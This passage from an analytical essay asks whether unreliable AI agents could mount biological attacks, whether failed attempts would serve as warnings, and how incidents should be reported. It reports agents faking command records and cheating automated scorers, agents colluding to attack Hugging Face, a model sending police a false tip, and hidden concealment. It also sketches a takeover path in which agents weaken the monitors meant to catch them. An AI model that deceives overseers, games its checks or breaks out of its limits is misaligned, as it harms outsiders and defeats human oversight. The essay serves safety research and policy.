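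Moulange accepts that a written test can't measure hands-on skill. It also doesn't measure the patience and judgement needed to notice that a plan isn't working, which Aum lacked most. An erratic AI could know far more than Aum's scientists did and still be no better than Asahara at running a project.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of tasks modelled on a process that has both medical uses and potential for misuse. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The models ran without the filters that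 normally block dangerous biological questions.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked, so persistence and the chance to retry were not enough for most of them.

The AI group tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a moderate benefit remains possible.

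The trial weakens Moulange's argument, at least for beginners. The researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on the same virology test, yet participants often got wrong answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't tell when a model is wrong, whereas a trained person can. An AI that deceived an experienced technician might therefore get much closer to carrying out an attack than one that had to guide a student.

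It is unclear how well these results would apply to a real project. The researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project, which would have been harder. On the other hand, the models are now several generations old. The trial also paid participants to pursue a goal that someone else had set, whereas an AI directing an attack would have to stick to the goal on its own.

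### How long AI agents can work alone

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it has to succeed four times out of five.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. One METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours for the newer Claude Mythos.

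If a project would take an expert 200 hours and the risk of a fatal error is the same in every hour, an agent's chance of finishing is 0.5 to the power of 200/H, where H is its 50% horizon. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours would finish about once in 100,000 attempts. It would finish 12% of the time if its horizon were 66 hours, the top of the interval, and about once in a trillion attempts if it were 5 hours, the bottom. The interval for a single model therefore ranges from a serious threat to a negligible one. The constant risk is a simplification, since agents can recover from some errors.

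Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data on the horizons at 95% or 99%. This is a good reason not to leave an important job to an AI, but it is much less reassuring about an attack, because a pandemic weapon would be terrifying even if it worked only one time in twenty.

There are better reasons to doubt that the figures apply to a laboratory. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes limits that METR acknowledged. Software scores the tasks automatically, the agents don't have to deal with other agents, and few of the tasks penalize mistakes. In physical work, a single error can waste weeks and hard-to-replace materials. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task, and that the original measurements covered only software and research.

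Some of the measured successes are not genuine either. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR reviewed the successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. Cheating that may get an agent past an automatic scorer would not make a biological experiment work.

METR published harder tests of AI models in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models kept improving quickly where software could check the answer but were weaker at tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of those evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that, between June and October,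 the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted.

The rate at which time horizons are growing seems better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each reanalysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

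### What an AI would need to cause extinction

In 2025 RAND researchers examined whether an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, pathogens or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team expected to show that no scenario was a conclusive extinction threat. It concluded that a pandemic was a plausible threat, though extremely difficult to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves.

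The team concluded that an AI would fail to cause human extinction unless it met four conditions. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough to succeed, and keep operating without human support while it dealt with the survivors. Vermeer thought none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The report, as quoted in The Sociable, found extinction implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

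An erratic system would almost certainly fail to meet these conditions, because it would have to pursue a single aim even as the society that ran its computers collapsed. This is a strong reason to doubt that such a system could cause extinction. But Vermeer's team deliberately excluded lesser catastrophes from its analysis. A disease that killed one person in a thousand would kill about 8 million people, more than the reported deaths from COVID-19. Causing that many deaths would not require hunting down isolated survivors, the task that demands the most persistence.

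Vermeer also thinks that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

### How unreliable agents can still finish long projects

The calculation with 50 steps assumes that any error ends the project. If the agent instead notices half of its errors and can redo each failed step once, again with a 95% chance of success, it finishes the project 26% of the time instead of 8%. If it notices 90% of its errors, it finishes 70% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

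Such corrections depend on recognising a mistake. Agents don't do this well, judging by how much Kaddour and colleagues' models overrated their own finished repairs. A mistake in a laboratory may also not show for weeks, whereas a program that fails a test can be run again in seconds at almost no cost.

Several agents can also share the work, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose the 50 steps form five stages of ten, and three agents attempt each stage independently. If each agent has a 60% chance of completing a stage, at least one of the three completes it about 94% of the time. If the group can recognise the successful result and pass it on, it finishes the project about 72% of the time, even though no individual agent has become more reliable.

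Repeated attempts are much easier with software than with physical work, where each one needs its own materials and laboratory space. Involving more orders and more people also makes it more likely that someone will notice the attack being prepared. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, in which case they would all fail at the same point.

People could keep an attack going even if the AI behind it is erratic. Aum's impulsive leader had a steady workforce because ordinary members seem to have staffed the group's production facilities, often without knowing what they were for. Similarly, if an AI tricked a company into doing some of the work, the company's staff might carry on with the order after the AI lost interest. But if someone who knows the purpose keeps the project going, that person is effectively its planner, and the threat of prison may deter them even if nothing deters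 the AI.

The continuity of a long project may come from the task itself. A model with no lasting aims will keep returning to the same project if its instructions tell it to, or if it finds its earlier plan in a shared file. Agents have already stayed effective for days with no apparent aim beyond passing a test. An AI could therefore do weeks of connected work without holding any one goal for that long.

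### Between competence and deterrability

The systems that matter most are competent enough to cause serious harm but too short-sighted or fixated for defences to deter them. Such systems can exist only if an AI can become skilled and persistent enough to cause a given amount of harm before it gives enough weight to its prospects that poor odds or a likely penalty would dissuade it. If none could, any system capable of an attack could also be deterred, and the reassuring argument would be correct.

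Carrying out a plan and deciding whether it is worthwhile are different abilities, and an AI system can have one without the other. This weakens the argument, which depends on coherence being a single quality that a system has more or less of.

| System | Could it sustain a long project? | What might make it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic | Probably not, unless people or instructions keep it on course | Chance, more than any defence |
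| Myopic | Only if each stage pays off quickly | An obstacle near the start |
| Fixated on its task | Yes, while the project seems to serve the task | Seeing that the project is useless, or getting credit for stopping |
| Reckless | Yes | Very poor odds, but not penalties |
| Planner that fears failure | Yes | Poor odds or a likely penalty |

The reassuring argument applies well to an erratic system and fairly well to a myopic one. It hardly applies to a fixated or reckless system, which may work very consistently without regard for what happens afterwards. Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents were fixated.

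For a catastrophic attack, the range between the thresholds is probably narrow at present and may be empty. METR's tests and the trial by Hong and colleagues both support this, but neither covered current agents doing biological work.

### Whether the range widens as AI improves

More capable agents will need less outside help to finish long projects. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months, as METR's original chart suggested, it would rise from 12 hours in February 2026 to 200 hours by about mid-2027. Naam's figures suggest that agents' performance on real work will lag well behind, and their performance on laboratory work may lag further. Olvera points out that robotics and automated laboratories might also reduce the competence an attacker needs. More capable agents and easier work would both lower the first threshold.

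Growing capability might also make systems easier to deter. To manage a project that takes months and depends on other people, an AI has to anticipate what could stop it, so it should at least notice strong defences. However, it may then look for a way around them instead of giving up. The Mythos 5 agent that attacked a project on GitHub saw the danger of exposure and hid what it was doing.

How far the second threshold moves therefore depends a good deal on training. If developers reward agents for finishing tasks by almost any means, the agents may become better at long projects without becoming more inclined to abandon a bad one, which would widen the range. If developers also reward agents for stopping when a task has no permitted solution, the range might stay narrow. Anthropic's results give some hope of this, since its newer models were much less willing than Mythos 5 to take severely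 harmful actions.

### Smaller harms

Smaller harms require far less persistence. An agent that completes each step 95% of the time will finish a plan of five dependent steps 77% of the time, so even a fairly erratic system could steal sensitive data, damage a laboratory's records or cause a false alarm. It might also unintentionally cause an accident by giving a technician bad instructions. Many agents are already competent enough to cause harm on this scale, and few of them think about the consequences.

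Most of these harms would stay small. A stolen file doesn't copy itself to other laboratories, and a damaged machine stops causing damage once someone switches it off. The agents Aum used in its attempted biological attacks would not have spread from person to person even if the attacks had worked.

A contagious disease is the exception, because the amount of harm no longer depends on how much work the attacker does. The AI would have to be competent until the release, which is still demanding, but the outbreak would continue even if the AI then forgot its plan.

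## Crude attempts as early warnings

An AI that is too unreliable to finish a biological attack might still start one. Some people who work on AI risk hope that unreliable systems will try something harmful early and fail visibly, giving people time to act before more capable systems arrive. AI researchers call an event like this a warning shot.

The first attempts would plausibly be crude, because careful systems would still be waiting. Among many misaligned systems, at least one is likely to act rashly, and the first to act would probably be one that badly overrated its chances of success.

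In the online discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, the original poster defined a warning shot as an event that makes many of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. To qualify, it had to change the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical. One reply called this a high bar, since even COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics that could end humanity.

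The poster thought such events unlikely, arguing that the range between an AI too weak to frighten anyone and one capable enough to take over is narrow, and that an AI in that range would realise this and wait. The person who replied accepted that the range might be narrow for taking over a country, but not for killing a lot of people. The AI would also wait only if it planned patiently, which an erratic or fixated system might not do. Another participant suggested that badly designed systems might even stop themselves, for example by unknowingly destroying the data centre they run on, though perhaps only after doing a lot of damage.

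### The public record

According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, by October 2026 there was no public evidence that an AI agent had independently begun a biological weapons project, obtained biological materials, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent or released a pathogen. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the same outlet's roundup of biosecurity news from late November, lists no such attempt either.

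A news roundup is not a systematic search, and the public record can't include attempts that nobody recognised. How reassuring the record is depends on how often a dangerous AI would have made a visible attempt.

### What an attempt or a quiet year reveals

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that an AI system is erratic and misaligned, a 10% chance that it is strategic and misaligned, and an 80% chance that it is benign. In any year, an erratic system has a 60% chance of making a crude attempt that people notice. A strategic system has a 2% chance, because it usually waits. A benign system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that looks like an attempt. All these numbers are invented.

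Officials can use Bayes' rule to find the new probabilities. They multiply the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of what they saw if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. For a visible attempt, the products are 0.06, 0.002 and 0.008, which add up to 0.07. The probability that the system is erratic is therefore 0.06/0.07, or about 86%.

| Type of system | At the start | After a visible attempt | After one quiet year | After five quiet years |
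|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic and misaligned | 10% | 86% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Strategic and misaligned | 10% | 3% | 11% | 11% |
| Benign | 80% | 11% | 85% | 89% |

A quiet year is good evidence that the system isn't erratic, but almost no evidence of whether it is strategic. A strategic system would have a quiet year 98% of the time and a benign one 99% of the time, so even five quiet years hardly help officials tell them apart. Strong defences would make this even harder, because a strategic system that they deterred would look just like a benign one.

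In the table, an attempt lowers the probability that a system is strategic to 3%, but that figure applies only to the system that made the attempt. An attempt should increase concern about the same developer's other models, because the training that produced one misaligned system might also have produced a patient one.

A chance of 60% a year is probably much too high for a biological attempt by current systems, which would struggle to get far enough for anyone to notice. At 5%, a year without a known attempt would lower the probability of "erratic" only from 10% to 9.6%. The absence of known biological attempts so far is therefore weak evidence even about erratic systems.

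### How a failed attempt can pass without warning anyone

A failed attempt is useful as a warning only if someone detects it, traces it to an AI, rules out human misuse and test artefacts, and reports it to people who then act. If each of these five steps worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about 17% of attempts would lead to action.

Failed attempts are difficult to detect because they may have few visible effects. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed so completely that the authorities did not recognise them for years. AI agents have already taken unauthorised actions that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports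 that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The model's action went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

Tracing an attempt to an AI can fail even when the evidence is digital. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had made crude, apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada in May and June 2026. The activity resembled that of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce couldn't confidently link it to the company. Biological evidence may be harder to trace. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warned that the United States was not fully ready to determine who was responsible for the next biological attack. Even if genetic analysis identified the laboratory that made the material, it might not reveal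 that an AI had placed the order.

Investigators must also work out whether a person was behind the attempt. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people may have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work, which enhances viruses to study them. Anthropic noted that intent is hard to determine, particularly when skilled users hide their motives. If investigators often mistook human misuse for an AI's own attempt, the 1% figure for benign systems might be 10% instead. An apparent attempt would then raise the probability that the system is "erratic" to only about 42%.

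The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real attempt as a product of the test. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns that the results of AISI's hacking exercise are not a failure rate for ordinary products, because the test conditions were unusual. But a developer could use the same argument to explain away almost anything that happens in a test.

Replaying an incident can help settle such questions, but it works least well for erratic systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, pointed out that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. If replays fail to reproduce a rare lapse, the developer might conclude that the first attempt was a fluke.

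Developers have often been slow to report incidents. The TechRadar article states that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system, and that Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's May breach of outside companies. The article counts roughly 30 incidents that four leading developers disclosed between July and October, but says the true number is probably over 80.

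Even a prompt and accurate report may not lead to action. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the danger of superintelligence, gives the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering and agreeing with its users. The problem persisted in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases that ended in psychosis and suicide. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends preparing emergency protocols in advance. That seems wise, because participants at the NIST workshop warned that agents' failures might unfold faster than people could respond.

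### Was the attack on Hugging Face a warning?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, said that in her personal view it was a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Six months earlier, publicly known cases of cheating typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual agents' runs. She felt the attack was more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover.

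The takeover she has in mind would begin inside an AI company. Agents would set up a hidden operation on the company's computers, bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. At the end of August she thought leading agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months, though she was not predicting a takeover in that time.

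She thinks there may be no clearer warning because the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked records in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Agents that put the same effort into fooling human investigators might leave far less evidence.

Critics of the industry take a less alarming view, blaming many of the year's incidents on security lapses at the companies, the Associated Press reports. Such lapses explain how agents reached outside systems, but not why the agents then attacked those systems. Still, better security would have prevented much of the harm, whatever led the agents to attack.

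Cotra's case that the attack was unusually serious is stronger than her suggestion that it may be the last clear warning. Visible incidents have continued, including in October, when Gemini agents conspicuously probed Epoch AI's website. But none of the later incidents shows that a more careful group of agents would be as easy to catch.

### METR's call for independent investigations

In response to the attack, METR urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes questions about what happened, including whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It also describes questions about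 the cause, such as whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

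The attack on Hugging Face shows why the cause matters. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke in were looking for information about the scorer, but OpenAI's early account was that they were stealing the answers to their tests. A company that believed that account might have guarded its answers better without addressing the real reason for the attack.

Earlier warnings did not prevent OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions and, in some cases, concealed what they had done. When the attack came two months later, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

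### Correcting only what people can see

Developers can correct only the failures they find. A reply in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* predicts that they will gradually eliminate every kind of failure except the patient, treacherous ones. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise expects companies to retrain a model until its bad behaviour is rare but not gone.

Suppose there are 100 misaligned systems, half erratic and half strategic, with the same yearly chances of a visible attempt as before. Developers correct every system they catch. After two years, about 8 erratic and 48 strategic systems remain. The strategic share has risen from 50% to 86%, but the number of strategic systems has not grown, and the total has fallen by almost half. Correcting visible failures has made the world safer, even though the remaining systems are harder to find.

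The result is worse if correction teaches some systems to hide. If a quarter of the erratic systems that developers catch learn to conceal their behaviour, there will be about 58 hidden misaligned systems after two years, compared with 50 at the start. Developers therefore need to check whether retraining has removed a harmful tendency or only its visible signs, which they could do with tests kept out of training.

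Learning to hide doesn't by itself make a system easier to deter, since a fixated system could conceal its behaviour and still disregard its prospects.

### Repeated near misses and complacency

A long series of harmless failures might also make people less worried. Engineers found damage to the seals on the space shuttle's boosters after several flights, and in 1986 a seal failed and destroyed *Challenger*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA had gradually come to accept this damage as normal, partly because the shuttles kept returning safely.

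Officials could make the same mistake with AI if five crude biological attempts failed in a row and they concluded that the defences were sound. Even if each attempt had a 20% chance of success, all five would fail about a third of the time. The attempts might also have failed because the AI systems were incompetent, in which case the failures would be little evidence of how the defences would perform against a more competent attacker.

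Near misses can be early warnings, which is a reason to examine them closely. Investigators can ask what stopped each attempt and whether the same thing would have stopped a more capable system. Governments and developers can also decide in advance which events will lead them to pause a model, so that they don't have to agree on what is alarming after they have grown used to such events.

### The US practices on control incidents

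On 16 October 2026, three American agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary guidance on such incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

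In a control incident, as the agencies define it, an agent breaks an explicit or implicit limit without being instructed to. If the agent followed hidden instructions planted by an attacker, the agencies treat its action as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

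The guidance contains ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | What organisations should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit agents' access, state the bounds of each task, rehearse responses |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity and protect the monitoring from the agents |
| Respond | Preserve evidence, stop the agents involved and pause similar ones |
| Recover | Check that the controls work before restarting |
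| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public |

Organisations should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that people should verify the key facts of an incident, and that models from a different family should cross-check them. Before restarting, organisations should confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. After an incident during training, they should recover in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect, for example by teaching the model to hide it.

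The agencies ask organisations to share control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, but the guidance creates no new duty to do so. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The TechRadar article criticises the guidance for addressing the organisations that run the agents but not the outsiders whose systems the agents attack. That gap would matter in biology, where a supplier or laboratory might be the first to notice something wrong.

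### What biological near misses would need

The official definition of a control incident extends beyond computers. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, contact with outsiders and control of physical equipment, so an agent ordering laboratory materials without instructions could qualify. If a safeguard stopped the order at the last moment, the event could count as a near miss. But the definition applies only if nobody instructed the agent, and establishing that may take weeks. A biological reporting system should therefore accept reports before anyone knows whether a person, an AI or an accident was responsible.

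It would also need reports from DNA suppliers, contract laboratories and the operators of automated laboratories. Each might see only one strange request, whereas the developer could see the agent's whole plan. Health authorities should also receive urgent reports, because neither centre named in the guidance is a public health body.

Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record for near misses. It would cover the agent's original task and tools, what the agent did beyond that task, how people detected and contained it, any effect on outsiders, and the conditions for restarting. The record would keep observed actions separate from guesses about intent. For biological work, Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organisations also log human approvals, refusals and overrides, along with the agent's stated reasons for important decisions.

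The record of a biological attempt should say whether the agent obtained any materials, where they are now and whether anyone might have been exposed, because a parcel already sent can still arrive after the agent is shut down. The record should also state how many agents had similar access, because one near miss among 100 agents suggests a much bigger problem than one among a million.

Detailed reports could help an attacker, so developers and suppliers would have to send them confidentially and publish only a summary. Those who report would also need some protection from punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar rule could cover a laboratory that reported its own mistake, but not one that had knowingly ignored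 warnings.

Work on shared reporting has only begun. Participants at the May workshop wanted common formats for documenting incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing as an area for future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering separate guidance on harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. That guidance could include biological near misses, but it would help only if suppliers and small laboratories could afford to follow it.
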